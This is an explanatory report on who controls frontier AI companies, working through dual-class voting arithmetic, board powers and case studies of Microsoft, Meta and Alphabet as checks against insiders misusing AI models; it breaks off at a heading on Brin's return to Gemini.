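# Who can command a frontier AI company: founder votes, trusts and boards at Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX/xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic

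## How votes, boards and officers decide who commands a company

Corporate control is the power to decide what a company does and who runs it. Three groups share this power in an American corporation. The shareholders own the company, the board of directors oversees it and appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and the officers, including the chief executive, run it from day to day. The division of power varies considerably among the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. Founders hold shares with extra votes at Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent) and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. At Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, a trust elects most of the board, and the founders vote a special share of their own.

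These arrangements affect the risk that insiders misuse a powerful AI company, because whoever directs the company can order staff to retrain its models or use its computers for private purposes. If nobody can overrule or dismiss that person, the main protection left inside the company is that staff may refuse, and AI systems that do the staff's work could remove that protection too.

### From a shareholder's vote to an engineer's task

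A corporation's shareholders elect its directors, usually once a year. The directors choose, and can dismiss, the chief executive. The chief executive hires and directs the staff, and through them controls the company's bank accounts, data centers and models.

Directors have power only as a board, which acts by vote, normally a majority of those present at a meeting. A single director has no authority to give employees orders. Under the corporate statute of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the board either manages the company or directs its management. Boards of big companies direct management. They approve the budget, large acquisitions and the chief executive's pay, and leave nearly everything else to the officers.

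Command of a company is the practical ability to decide how its money, staff, computers and models are used. It can rest on holding votes or on giving orders, but these are different powers and work at different speeds.

Suppose a shareholder has 60% of the votes at an AI company but no job or board seat there, and she wants the company to give an unreleased model to a political ally. The engineers do not work for her, and the chief executive can refuse. She would then have to replace enough directors, either at the next annual meeting or sooner if the company's rules let a large shareholder call a special meeting or act by written consent. The new directors would have to dismiss the chief executive and find a successor willing to hand over the model. They might also refuse, because directors owe the company and all its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully.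 Courts also place some limits on controlling shareholders themselves. All this takes time and leaves a record. She may not need to do any of it, because a chief executive who knows she can replace the board has a strong reason to listen to her. Outsiders cannot easily measure how often such private influence works.

By contrast, a chief executive with almost no votes can give an order in the morning that takes effect by the afternoon. To stop it, the directors have to find out about it, meet, assemble a majority and appoint a replacement, and the staff have to follow that person. Any of these steps can fail. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023 but could not make the dismissal last.

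A company has the fewest checks when its chief executive also holds most of the votes, because the same person then gives the orders and picks the directors who could object to them.

### How a minority of the shares can carry a majority of the votes

By default, each share carries one vote. A company can change this in its charter, the certificate of incorporation that sets out the classes of shares and the rights of each. Under a dual-class structure, some shares carry more votes than others. Founders usually hold the supervoting shares, often with ten votes each, and the public buys shares with one vote each. Supervoting shares commonly convert to ordinary shares when sold, so a founder can sell the stock but not the extra votes.

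The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose one person owns a fraction *f* of the company and holds all of the shares that carry *k* votes, while everyone else's shares carry one vote. If there are *N* shares in total, the holder casts *kfN* votes and the others cast (1 − *f*)*N*. Dividing the holder's votes by the sum of the two gives:

votes = *kf* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*f*)

A majority requires *f* > 1/(*k* + 1). With ten-vote shares, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1% of the company, and an owner of 13% has 1.3/2.17 of the votes, or about 60%. A few companies have gone further. Lyft and Pinterest went public with twenty-vote shares, which lower the threshold to 1/21, a little under 5%.

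| Fraction of the company owned | Votes with ten-vote shares | Votes with twenty-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 51% |
| 9.1% | 50% | 67% |
| 13% | 60% | 75% |
| 20% | 71% | 83% |
| 30% | 81% | 90% |

The gap between votes and ownership is a holder's share of the votes minus their share of the company's value. Someone who owns 13% of a company through shares with ten votes each, when all other shares carry one, has about 60% of the votes, a gap of about 47 percentage points. The gap roughly measures how far someone can impose a decision while other people bear most of the cost.

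The formula assumes that nobody else has supervoting shares, which is often false early on. In a company with 100 shares, the founder might have 13 ten-vote shares and some early investors 7 more. The founder then casts 130 votes out of 280, or 46%. If the investors sell, their shares become ordinary one-vote shares, the total falls to 217 votes, and the founder's portion rises to 60%. A holder can therefore gain a majority without buying any shares, by keeping supervoting shares while other insiders sell theirs.

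Issuing new voting shares, by contrast, weakens the founder's control. If the company in the formula's simple case raises money by selling ordinary one-vote shares, the founder's 13% shrinks, reaching the 9.1% threshold once the number of shares has grown by 43%. This constrains a company that pays for data centers with stock. The company can avoid the problem by issuing shares with no votes, which dilute the founder's ownership but not the founder's voting power. In that case, *f* must be the founder's fraction of the voting shares only.

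Stock exchanges call a listed company a "controlled company" when one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange exempt controlled companies from some rules on board independence, including the rule that most directors must be independent, but still require an independent audit committee. Although the legal threshold is 50%, a holder can have effective control with less because some shareholders never vote. If holders of 80% of the votes take part in an election, someone with 45% of the total casts 56% of the votes in that election.

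A charter can also include a sunset clause, which ends the special votes after a set number of years or after an event such as the founder's death or a fall in the founder's stake below some level. Without one, the usual way to end the special votes is to amend the charter, which generally takes a proposal from the board and then a shareholder vote. A founder with a majority of the votes can defeat the amendment, so investors who want a sunset clause do best to get it before the company goes public.

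A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both PBCs. This legal form changes what directors must weigh but not who elects them, so a founder could hold 60% of the votes in a PBC, as in any other company.

### Fixed percentages and weighted directors

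Some arrangements give a person control that has no fixed relation to the number of shares they own, so the formula above does not apply to these arrangements.

A company's charter can set a share's voting power as a percentage. If a single share carries a proportion *p* of the vote, it has *p*/(1 − *p*) votes for every vote that all the other shares cast together. At 50.1%, that is slightly more than one for one. The share's number of votes grows automatically as the company issues stock, so its percentage stays the same. New stock can dilute the votes of a founder with ten-vote shares, but the holder of a 50.1% share could see their ownership fall close to zero and still win every vote the share covers. Anthropic's Class F share works this way, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. An entity may hold such a share, in which case control depends on how the people behind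 the entity decide.

The other device works at the board level. Directors normally have one vote each, but Delaware lets a charter give some directors more. The best-known example in AI is Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Stephanie Palazzolo and Natasha Mascarenhas of The Information (2025), in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*, reported that she was close to raising $2 billion, at a valuation of $10 billion, from investors led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to documents given to potential investors, she would have as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one.

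That would give Murati five votes against the other directors' four on a board of five, and nine against eight on a board of nine. Investors could not outvote her by adding directors, because she would gain a vote for each one added.

A director with most of the board's votes has more direct control than someone with most of the share votes, who has to elect directors and hope that they act as expected. The director can settle the budget or the choice of chief executive at the next meeting, and if she is the chief executive, the board cannot dismiss her without her consent. But she holds the extra votes only as a director, so whoever can remove her from the board can take them away. To be secure, she would also need enough share votes to keep her seat, or a contractual right to it. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas noted that founders of sought-after startups commonly hold special shares already.

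It is unconfirmed whether the signed documents kept these terms, though the story is often repeated. The Information described a round that had not closed. Fortune (2025) carried the same terms that week but relied on The Information, so it is not a second confirmation. The evidence shows at most that investors saw these terms in the spring of 2025. Murati was still chief executive in January 2026, when three members of the founding team were leaving for OpenAI (Kahn and Goldman, 2026), and board votes could not oblige them to stay.

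### Four questions, and Microsoft's answers to them

To compare companies with such different machinery, it helps to put the same four questions to each:

1. Who chooses the directors?
2. Who can dismiss the chief executive?
3. Who can give orders about money, staff and models?
4. Who can change the rules?

The smallest controlling group is the fewest people whose agreement is enough to decide a given matter. A trust or company counts as the fewest people who can decide for it, so a trust whose five trustees decide by majority counts as three people, and a company with one owner counts as one. The number can differ between matters within the same company. For example, it may take one person to start a training run, six to dismiss that person and thousands to rewrite the charter.

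Being able to block a decision is different from being able to make it. Where an amendment needs two thirds of the votes, a holder of 34% can block it but cannot pass it alone. The count depends on the time frame. The 60% shareholder from the earlier example can decide alone who will be running the company next year, but has no say in what its computers do tonight.

Microsoft is a useful baseline because it is widely held, with no dominant shareholder, and its founders no longer run it. Listed American companies send shareholders a proxy statement before a vote. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025*, dated 21 October 2025, describes a single class of shares with one vote each. Shareholders elect every director every year, and in an uncontested election a nominee needs a majority of the votes cast.

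No individual comes close to controlling that election. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, directly owned 486,763 shares after a sale on 1 September 2026, less than 0.01% of the company, according to the investor news service MarketBeat in *Retail Employees Superannuation Pty Ltd* (2026). MarketBeat put the holding of State Street, a large asset manager, at about 316 million shares, which is still only about 4% of the votes.

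When ownership is dispersed, shareholders mostly choose from a list that somebody else wrote. At Microsoft, the board proposes the candidates on the advice of a committee of independent directors. Outside shareholders have two ways to intervene, though neither is quick or lets a single fund manager take over. Shareholders with 15% of the stock can call a special meeting, so four holders of State Street's size would be enough. A group of up to 20 shareholders that has held 3% for three years can also put its own candidates on the company's ballot, up to two people or a fifth of the board, whichever is greater.

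Microsoft's 2026 slate came about in the usual way, with the board nominating John Collison. *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026) reported the nomination from that year's proxy statement and said that Hugh Johnston and Reid Hoffman would leave in December. *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), from the German investor site AktienCheck, added that Emma Walmsley would also leave and that the board was expected to have eleven members after the annual meeting. Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page gave the meeting date as 8 December 2026.

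Microsoft's board can dismiss Nadella, and he does not control it. Of the twelve nominees for director in 2025, all but Nadella were independent. The independent directors elected him chairman and chief executive, and they appoint a chairman every year. The board evaluates him annually, plans for his succession and keeps an emergency plan in case he has to be replaced at once. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, where the law allows a board to remove an officer at any time, with or without cause. On a board of eleven with everyone voting, six directors can remove him even if he votes against it.

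Nadella chairs the board that can dismiss him as chief executive, and he still held both posts in May 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced a new director. One of the four shareholder proposals for the December 2026 meeting would separate the two jobs, and the board recommended a vote against it, according to AktienCheck. Microsoft relies instead on a lead independent director, Sandra Peterson. She has the final say over the board's agenda, can call the independent directors together without Nadella, and can authorize the hiring of lawyers and advisers who report directly to the board. That last power matters because a board that suspects its chief executive needs facts that did not come from him.

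Nadella gives the day-to-day orders at Microsoft. Senior managers under him develop and carry out the strategy and run operations, while the board reviews the budget, the capital plan and major acquisitions. The full board oversees the risks in Microsoft's AI strategy, and a committee oversees its responsible-AI policies, both largely through briefings from management. The board schedules reviews of cybersecurity at least quarterly. Internal auditors, who report to the audit committee, give the directors another source of information. Even so, a chief executive who wanted to misuse a model could do a good deal between quarterly reviews. Under this baseline, there is a credible prospect that directors who do not owe him their seats would dismiss him afterward.

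The board revises Microsoft's corporate governance framework every summer on its own authority. The articles of incorporation, as Washington State calls the charter, are harder to change. Generally, the board must propose an amendment and shareholders must then approve it. Nadella's shares would carry fewer than one in ten thousand of the votes.

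## Meta: one founder with a majority of the votes

Mark Zuckerberg is the founder, chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's directors can dismiss him, but he has enough votes to replace all of them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has almost no say in who sits on the board that can dismiss him.

### 13.5% of the shares and 60.8% of the votes

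Meta's Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. The table uses the share counts for 1 April 2026 from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Meta's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), gives the same totals for each class on 24 April.

| | Zuckerberg | All holders | Zuckerberg's portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 639,347 | 2,196,045,588 | 0.03% |
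| Class B shares | 341,823,978 | 342,377,716 | 99.8% |
| All shares | 342,463,325 | 2,538,423,304 | 13.5% |
| Votes | 3,418,879,127 | 5,619,822,748 | 60.8% |

Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes exceeds his share of ownership by about 47 percentage points. He holds his Class B shares through a trust and several companies, but he is the only trustee and controls the companies, so nobody else has to agree to how he votes. He can therefore decide an ordinary shareholder vote at Meta alone. BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Meta lists, has 2.8% of the votes. Elon Musk has a larger majority at SpaceX.

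Meta is a controlled company, but it has chosen to have a mostly independent board. Every director except Zuckerberg counts as independent, and only independent directors sit on the board's standing committees. This choice rests on Meta's own guidelines, so a later board could reverse it.

### The board that supervises him

Suppose Meta's independent directors decided that Zuckerberg was misusing the company's AI models and wanted him out.

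1. Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion. On a board of twelve with everyone voting, seven directors could dismiss him.
2. He would still have 60.8% of the votes, because they do not depend on his job.
3. Delaware law lets a majority of the votes remove directors at any time, with or without cause, if the directors all serve one-year terms, as Meta's do. He might not even need a meeting. Under the terms in Facebook's 2012 prospectus, shareholders can act by written consent for as long as Class B shares carry most of the votes.
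4. He could fill the empty seats with people willing to reappoint him.

The dismissal might last only days, or somewhat longer if the directors went to court. During that time the staff would have a different chief executive, which could matter in an emergency. But directors who can foresee that the dismissal would be reversed have little reason to attempt it.

Zuckerberg's position at an annual meeting is just as strong. The twelve candidates with the most votes win, and withholding votes from a candidate has no effect. Even if every other shareholder backed a rival list, each rival would get at most 2.20 billion votes, against 3.42 billion for each of Zuckerberg's candidates.

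Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that director John Elkann received about 4.110 billion votes at the shareholder meeting of 27 May 2026, with 859 million withheld. He kept his seat, but if Zuckerberg voted for every nominee, only 691 million of Elkann's votes came from other shareholders, or 45% of the outside votes. Meta had disclosed that Elkann attended fewer than 75% of his board and committee meetings in 2025, which it attributed to unavoidable conflicts.

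Only a committee of independent directors can recommend board candidates, and the board cannot nominate anyone without the committee's approval. The committee's chair, Peggy Alford, was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Zuckerberg's philanthropic organization, from 2017 to 2019. Nasdaq's test of independence mainly concerns a director's ties to the company, so a director can pass it while owing the seat to the controlling shareholder. Zuckerberg can also get around the committee by nominating candidates as a shareholder or by removing its members from the board.

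A consent order from a 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, is harder for Zuckerberg to escape because he cannot use his votes to end it. The directors who oversee privacy must be independent and meet set requirements, and only the nominating committee can recommend appointing or removing them. These directors also oversee the choice of an outside assessor, who reviews Meta's privacy program every two years. The consent order would be some obstacle if Zuckerberg told Meta to train a model on private messages, but much less of one if he told it to lend the model to a politician.

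In theory, the directors have one countermeasure: they could try to dilute Zuckerberg's majority by creating new preferred shares. The charter in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2021) lets them create up to 100 million of these shares and set the voting rights without asking shareholders. They would have to act before he removed them, then defend the move in court and against Nasdaq's rule protecting existing voting rights.

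Zuckerberg gives the orders between board meetings. The full board met eight times in 2025, and its risk and strategy committee, created that June, met twice.

### If he sells, leaves or dies

A Class B share becomes a Class A share when its holder transfers it, apart from certain permitted transfers. Zuckerberg would therefore lose his majority if he sold enough shares. If the total number of shares stayed the same, he could sell about 110 million, nearly a third of his holding, before that happened. He would then own about 9.1% of Meta, the point at which ten-vote shares carry half the votes if all other shares carry one vote each.

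Even below that level, he could block a sale of the company. A merger or other change of control needs the approval of most Class B shares until that class carries less than 35% of all votes. At the current share count, about 130 million Class B shares, or 5% of the company, would be enough to keep this veto.

The directors he had chosen would also become harder to replace. Once Class B shares carry less than half of the votes, Meta switches to staggered three-year terms, and only the board can fill vacancies. Shareholders could then elect only a third of the directors each year, so replacing a majority of a twelve-member board would take at least two annual meetings.

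Zuckerberg would keep all his votes if he left his job, and he could still replace the directors who chose his successor. Under the 2021 charter, Class B shares convert automatically if their holder makes a transfer that is not permitted, or if the holders of most Class B shares decide that they should. They do not convert when their holder resigns or after a set period.

If Zuckerberg died, the lead independent director, currently Robert Kimmitt, would become interim chair under Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*. Zuckerberg's shares would go to people or entities he has designated, according to a Meta risk disclosure reproduced on the investor site TipRanks. The new holders would have ten votes per share if the charter treats the bequest as a permitted transfer, and Zuckerberg would then have privately chosen the next person or group to control Meta. Otherwise, the shares would carry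 about 13.5% of the votes and nobody would have a majority.

### The 2016 plan for shares without votes

Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged in December 2015 to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. He would eventually have lost his majority of the votes by doing so. To avoid this, Facebook proposed in April 2016 to create Class C shares, which would carry no votes, and to give every shareholder two of them for each share they already held.

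Zuckerberg could then have sold or given away all his Class C shares, two thirds of his stake, without losing any votes. Only a third of Facebook's shares would have carried votes, so the 9.1% threshold would have applied only to that third. If nobody else had ten-vote shares, he could have controlled the company while owning about 3% of it.

Under the plan, Zuckerberg's shares would also have lost their extra votes if he resigned from the company's leadership, unless he left for a government post. Meta's 2021 charter lacks this concession.

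Shareholders sued in Delaware within days, arguing that the plan served Zuckerberg at their expense and that the committee of three independent directors who negotiated it had failed to protect them. Court filings showed that one of the three, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had texted Zuckerberg during the committee's discussions to tell him which arguments were working. Facebook defended the process as thorough and fair. Andreessen is still on the board, and Meta counts him as independent.

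Shareholders approved the plan in June 2016, an outcome Zuckerberg's majority guaranteed. Facebook withdrew it in September 2017, a few days before a trial at which he was due to testify, so the court never ruled on it. Zuckerberg explained that Facebook's share price had risen enough for him to fund his philanthropy and still keep control for 20 years or more.

The company spent more than $20 million defending the original lawsuit and paid more than $68 million to the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). That decision upheld the dismissal of a later suit that tried to recover the money from directors. The original lawsuit had stopped Zuckerberg from making it easier to keep control, but it didn't change his existing majority of the votes.

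### Control in use

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. By the end of the month, Zuckerberg had announced a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang as chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, joined to lead its product work.

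Meta also invested in funds managed by Friedman's venture firm, NFDG. Meta later disclosed that one of its directors, Patrick Collison, had an interest in one of the entities. The board decided that this did not compromise his independence.

Outside shareholders had no vote on these decisions. A company does not ordinarily need a shareholder vote to buy a minority stake for cash or reorganize its staff. Kimmitt told shareholders that the board had actively overseen Meta's investments in AI talent, models and infrastructure. He gave no example of a proposal that the directors had rejected or changed, though boards seldom publicize such disagreements.

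Meta's capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025, and it planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026. That upper figure is 72% of its 2025 revenue, which Meta (2026) reported as about $201 billion. If the whole $145 billion were wasted, Zuckerberg, with his 13.5% stake, would bear about $20 billion of the loss and other shareholders about $125 billion.

Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, also spends heavily on data centers, so this spending does not prove that founder control led Meta to spend this much. Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division, is a better example of persistence under a founder. Many investors objected to its cost when Meta's share price fell in 2022, but it still accounted for 18% of the company's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion.

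### What the other shareholders want

The investment firm NorthStar Asset Management (2026) argued that Meta's unequal voting rights had "insulated management from accountability." Its pension plan proposed that the board move to one vote per share, phasing out the unequal rights over seven years or another period the board could justify.

At the May 2026 meeting, the proposal received 1,312,681,056 votes in favor and 3,647,675,248 against, or 26.5% support. Meta does not report votes by class, but votes in favor and abstentions together came to less than half of Zuckerberg's total, so he must have cast most of his votes against it. If he cast all of them against it, the result among other shareholders was:

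outside votes against = 3,647,675,248 − 3,418,879,127 = 228,796,121

outside support = 1,312,681,056 / (1,312,681,056 + 228,796,121) = 85.2%

NorthStar put outside support for the same idea at 88% in 2025. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in a database for responsible investors, includes a figure of 84% for 2024 from the proposal's supporters. The supporters may have calculated their figures differently, but opposition to the share structure has clearly been strong for several years.

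The same calculation for other proposals in 2026 suggests that outside shareholders were not simply voting against management:

| Proposal | Support overall | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85% |
| Reporting of votes by share class | 20.1% | 65% |
| Report on the use of data in AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |

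They strongly supported changes that would give them more power over management, but most rejected the two AI proposals. Equal votes would therefore not necessarily bring closer supervision of Meta's AI.

The equal-vote proposal would only have asked the board to act, even if it had passed. Delaware law generally gives a class of shares a separate vote on any amendment that would reduce its special rights. Zuckerberg holds nearly all of the Class B shares, so he would have to agree to give up his control.

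### Do founders with extra votes run companies worse?

Meta's board answered the proposal by arguing that the share structure lets management focus on the long term. It added that "various studies" had found no harm to company performance. It did not name them, and several well-known studies have found harm.

These studies measure financial outcomes such as firm value, the use of cash and the quality of acquisitions. If a founder misused a company's AI to help a political ally without reducing profits, the results would not show it.

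In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) assembled a list of American dual-class companies from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, which made up roughly 6% of public companies. They compared each company's market value with the value of its assets, and estimated the effects of insiders' ownership and insiders' votes separately. Companies were worth more relative to their assets when insiders owned more of the stock, and less when insiders had more of the votes.

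Companies that adopt unequal votes may already differ from others, so it is hard to separate cause from effect. The researchers tried to address this by using traits that predict a dual-class structure, such as being a media company or being named after a person. The estimates stayed similar but became statistically weaker, so the causal claim is less secure than the correlation.

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) examined how value is lost at dual-class companies by comparing those with larger and smaller gaps between insiders' votes and ownership. Where the gap was larger, investors put a lower value on each extra dollar of company cash, and chief executives were paid more. These companies also more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value, and their capital spending added less value. The findings on acquisitions and capital spending are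 the most relevant to a company that buys AI startups and builds data centers, although the study predates the AI boom.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel's *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) explains why the danger grows as a controller's stake shrinks. Suppose a decision costs the company *C* and gives the controller a private benefit *B*. A controller who owns a fraction *f* of the company gains whenever *B* is greater than *fC*. At 13.5% ownership, a private benefit of $1 billion outweighs the controller's share of a company loss of up to $7.4 billion. At 5%, it outweighs the controller's share of a loss of up to $20 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel examined the charters of dual-class companies and found that the controller could keep control with less than 10% ownership in about four fifths of the companies, and with less than 5% in about two fifths.

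Their argument is the most relevant of these to political misuse, because the private benefit could be influence or status as well as money. But they describe an incentive and don't estimate how often controllers act on it.

Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani (2016) made the main case for founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*. A founder may see value in a plan that investors cannot check or do not believe in. If investors can dismiss the founder, they may abandon the plan before it has time to work. Goshen and Hamdani pointed to Henry Ford, who clashed with impatient investors in his early ventures before he succeeded with the Ford Motor Company. On this view, founders want control to carry out their plan, and if it succeeds, every shareholder gains in proportion to their shares. Goshen and Hamdani distinguished pursuing a business vision from using the company for private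 ends, which their argument does not justify.

Meta's share price can be used to argue both for and against Zuckerberg's control. According to Meta's figures, $100 invested in its stock at the end of 2020 was worth $44 at the end of 2022, when a more independent board might well have considered replacing him. By the end of 2025 the investment was worth $243, but the same amount invested in the companies Meta uses for comparison had grown to $445.

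The benefits of founder control may also fade with age. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched companies that went public from 1980 onward with unequal votes to similar companies with equal votes. The dual-class companies were worth more on average at the start, but the advantage disappeared within roughly six to nine years. The gap between the controllers' votes and ownership tended to widen over the same period. The pattern supports a sunset clause more than a ban on dual-class shares. Meta has been public since May 2012 and has no sunset clause.

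## Alphabet: two founders outside management and an AI lab inside the company

Alphabet is the parent of Google and of Google DeepMind, the lab that builds the Gemini models. Its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes, whereas Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta by himself. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in December 2019, and Sundar Pichai, who has almost no votes, has been chief executive since.

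### 52.7% of the votes, held by two people

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten, and its Class C shares none. The public can buy Class A and Class C shares on Nasdaq, while directors and executives hold 92% of the Class B shares. The table uses holdings as of 6 April 2026 from Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

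| | Page | Brin | Together | All holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 0 | 37,469 | 37,469 | 5,823,665,113 |
| Class B shares | 389,051,160 | 358,939,978 | 747,991,138 | 835,779,041 |
| Votes | 3,890,511,600 | 3,589,437,249 | 7,479,948,849 | 14,181,455,523 |
| Share of votes | 27.4% | 25.3% | 52.7% | 100% |

Neither founder can win a shareholder vote alone. At the annual meeting on 5 June 2026, holders of about 12.95 billion votes took part. If Page and Brin had voted on opposite sides of a proposal, the other shareholders would have decided it. Page would have needed about 47% of their votes to win, and Brin about 53%.

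No known agreement obliges the two founders to vote together, so the smallest group that can control a shareholder vote is two people at Alphabet and one at Meta. A founder who wanted Gemini to favor a political candidate would have to win over the other founder before he could credibly threaten to replace the directors. This check works only if the two are willing to oppose each other. They have worked together since the 1990s, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have ever voted differently because Alphabet keeps individual votes confidential.

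Alphabet does not appear to claim controlled-company status. Nasdaq treats several shareholders as a controlling group only if they have publicly filed a notice that they are acting together, and Alphabet lists Page and Brin as separate holders. The status would change little at present, because seven of the ten directors count as independent and only independent directors sit on the committees for audit, risk, pay and nominations.

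Outside shareholders also object to Alphabet's voting structure. NorthStar's pension plan, which proposed equal votes at Meta, was also the lead sponsor of a similar proposal at Alphabet. Supporters estimated that the proposal won 98% of outside votes in 2025, excluding all Class B votes. The board replied that the structure protects the company from short-term pressure and lets it make large, risky investments, such as in AI. The proposal failed again in June 2026, with about 31% support.

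### Shares without votes

Google paid for staff and acquisitions partly in stock, which would gradually have diluted its founders' votes. In 2012 it proposed creating a class of non-voting shares and giving shareholders one for each share they already held. Page and Brin could then have sold half of their stake without losing any votes. Many outside shareholders opposed the plan, but the founders' own votes helped pass it.

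Shareholders sued over Google's plan to issue Class C shares. Google settled in 2013 and issued the shares the next year, but the founders had to accept limits on selling theirs. The same limits apply to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Facebook later withdrew a similar plan.

These transfer restriction agreements, described in Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), bar each of the three men from owning more Class B shares than Class C shares. For example, a founder with 100 of each would have 1,000 votes. He could not sell 30 Class C shares and keep all his Class B shares. If his Class C holding fell to 70 anyway, 30 of his Class B shares would automatically become Class A shares, leaving him with 730 votes.

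The agreements roughly double the stake that Page and Brin need to keep control. Based on April share counts, they could sell about 71 million Class B shares, less than a tenth of their holding, before losing their joint majority. They would then still have to own about 11.2% of all Alphabet shares, including the Class C shares that the agreements make them keep. If the agreements let them sell all their Class C shares, 5.6% would be enough to keep control.

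Today the two founders must own at least 12.3% of the company between them, because each needs a Class C share for every Class B share. Their share of the votes therefore exceeds their ownership by at most about 40 percentage points, compared with 47 for Zuckerberg.

The limits would be hard to relax quietly. At least two independent directors who own no Class B shares would have to recommend the change. Every director other than Page and Brin, currently eight people, would then have to approve it, and Alphabet would have to announce it at least 30 days before it took effect. The founders could try to replace directors who refused, but that would attract attention and probably another lawsuit.

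The settlement also provides that once the founders' combined votes fall below 15%, the board must consider in good faith whether Alphabet should still have non-voting shares. The board does not have to abolish them.

The agreements limit what the founders can sell, but the Class C shares still protect their voting power from dilution. Alphabet pays employees in Class C stock, so even very large stock awards don't reduce Page and Brin's share of the vote. About 45% of all Alphabet shares now carry no votes.

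In June 2026, Alphabet sold about $18 billion of stock to the public, partly to pay for data centers. The stock was split almost equally between Class A and Class C shares. Alphabet also agreed to sell another $10 billion of stock to Berkshire Hathaway as part of the same fundraising. Together these sales would reduce the founders' share of the votes only from 52.7% to 52.6%. To bring that share below half through new stock alone, Alphabet would have to issue about 778 million Class A shares, worth more than $275 billion at the June offering price.

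### When a founder dies

The extra votes at Alphabet have no time limit, but Class B shares become Class A shares when their holder dies, so Page and Brin cannot leave their extra votes to their children. However, if one founder has arranged for the other to take over his votes, his shares keep ten votes each for nine months after his death.

The survivor would then control a majority of the votes on his own. After nine months, the inherited shares would drop to one vote each, and the survivor's own shares would carry about 34% of all votes if he were Brin, or 36% if he were Page. He would still be by far the largest voter, but would need support from other shareholders.

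Alphabet could also come under one person's control while both founders are alive. Its charter allows them to transfer Class B shares to each other without losing the extra votes, subject to the transfer restriction agreements. If the founders fell out or one retired completely, the other could therefore end up with the kind of control Zuckerberg has at Meta.

### Pichai gives the orders

Pichai held 227,560 voting shares in April 2026, or about one vote in every 62,000. His power comes from his job, in which he and the officers under him decide how to use Alphabet's staff, models and money within plans the board approves. In June 2026 Alphabet expected capital spending of $180 billion to $190 billion for the year, and it told investors that management would have broad discretion over the money from the stock sale.

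The officers serve at the board's discretion. With all ten directors voting, six could dismiss Pichai, and the founders have only two of the ten votes. Like Microsoft's chief executive, Pichai does not control his board, but he also answers to the two founders, who can replace it.

Suppose Page and Brin wanted to dismiss Pichai and the other directors refused. The founders would need a shareholder meeting, because Alphabet's shareholders cannot act by written consent. At the meeting they could use their majority to remove all eight other directors, with or without cause. Page and Brin would then be the only directors left, and they could fill the vacancies themselves because Alphabet's board has that right. The new board could dismiss Pichai the same day.

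The founders would probably not have to go that far, because the threat alone gives the directors and Pichai a reason to listen to them. Some directors also have long ties to the founders. John Doerr and Ram Shriram, early investors in Google, have sat on its board since the 1990s, though both count as independent under Nasdaq's rules.

Page and Brin also hold two of the three seats on the board's executive committee, and Pichai holds the third. The committee, which has no independent members, exists to act on certain high-level business and strategic matters. It did not meet in 2025, so there is no sign that the founders run Alphabet through it, but they would have a majority if the board started using it.

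Alphabet has some checks that Meta lacks. John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University, chairs the board as an independent director, so Pichai does not chair the body that can dismiss him. The independent directors meet without Pichai or the founders at every regular board meeting. In October 2025, the board created a risk and compliance committee with three independent members, which can investigate with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees. But it met once in 2025, and it depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it.

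The audit committee, also made up of independent directors, reviews private deals with the founders. For example, a company linked to Brin rents hangar space at an airfield from Alphabet, which charged it about $8.4 million between January 2025 and March 2026. The committee compared the terms with market prices and judged them fair. This review works for a lease, which has a contract and a price, but the committee might never learn that a founder had asked a researcher for a favor.

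### Brin's return to Gemini

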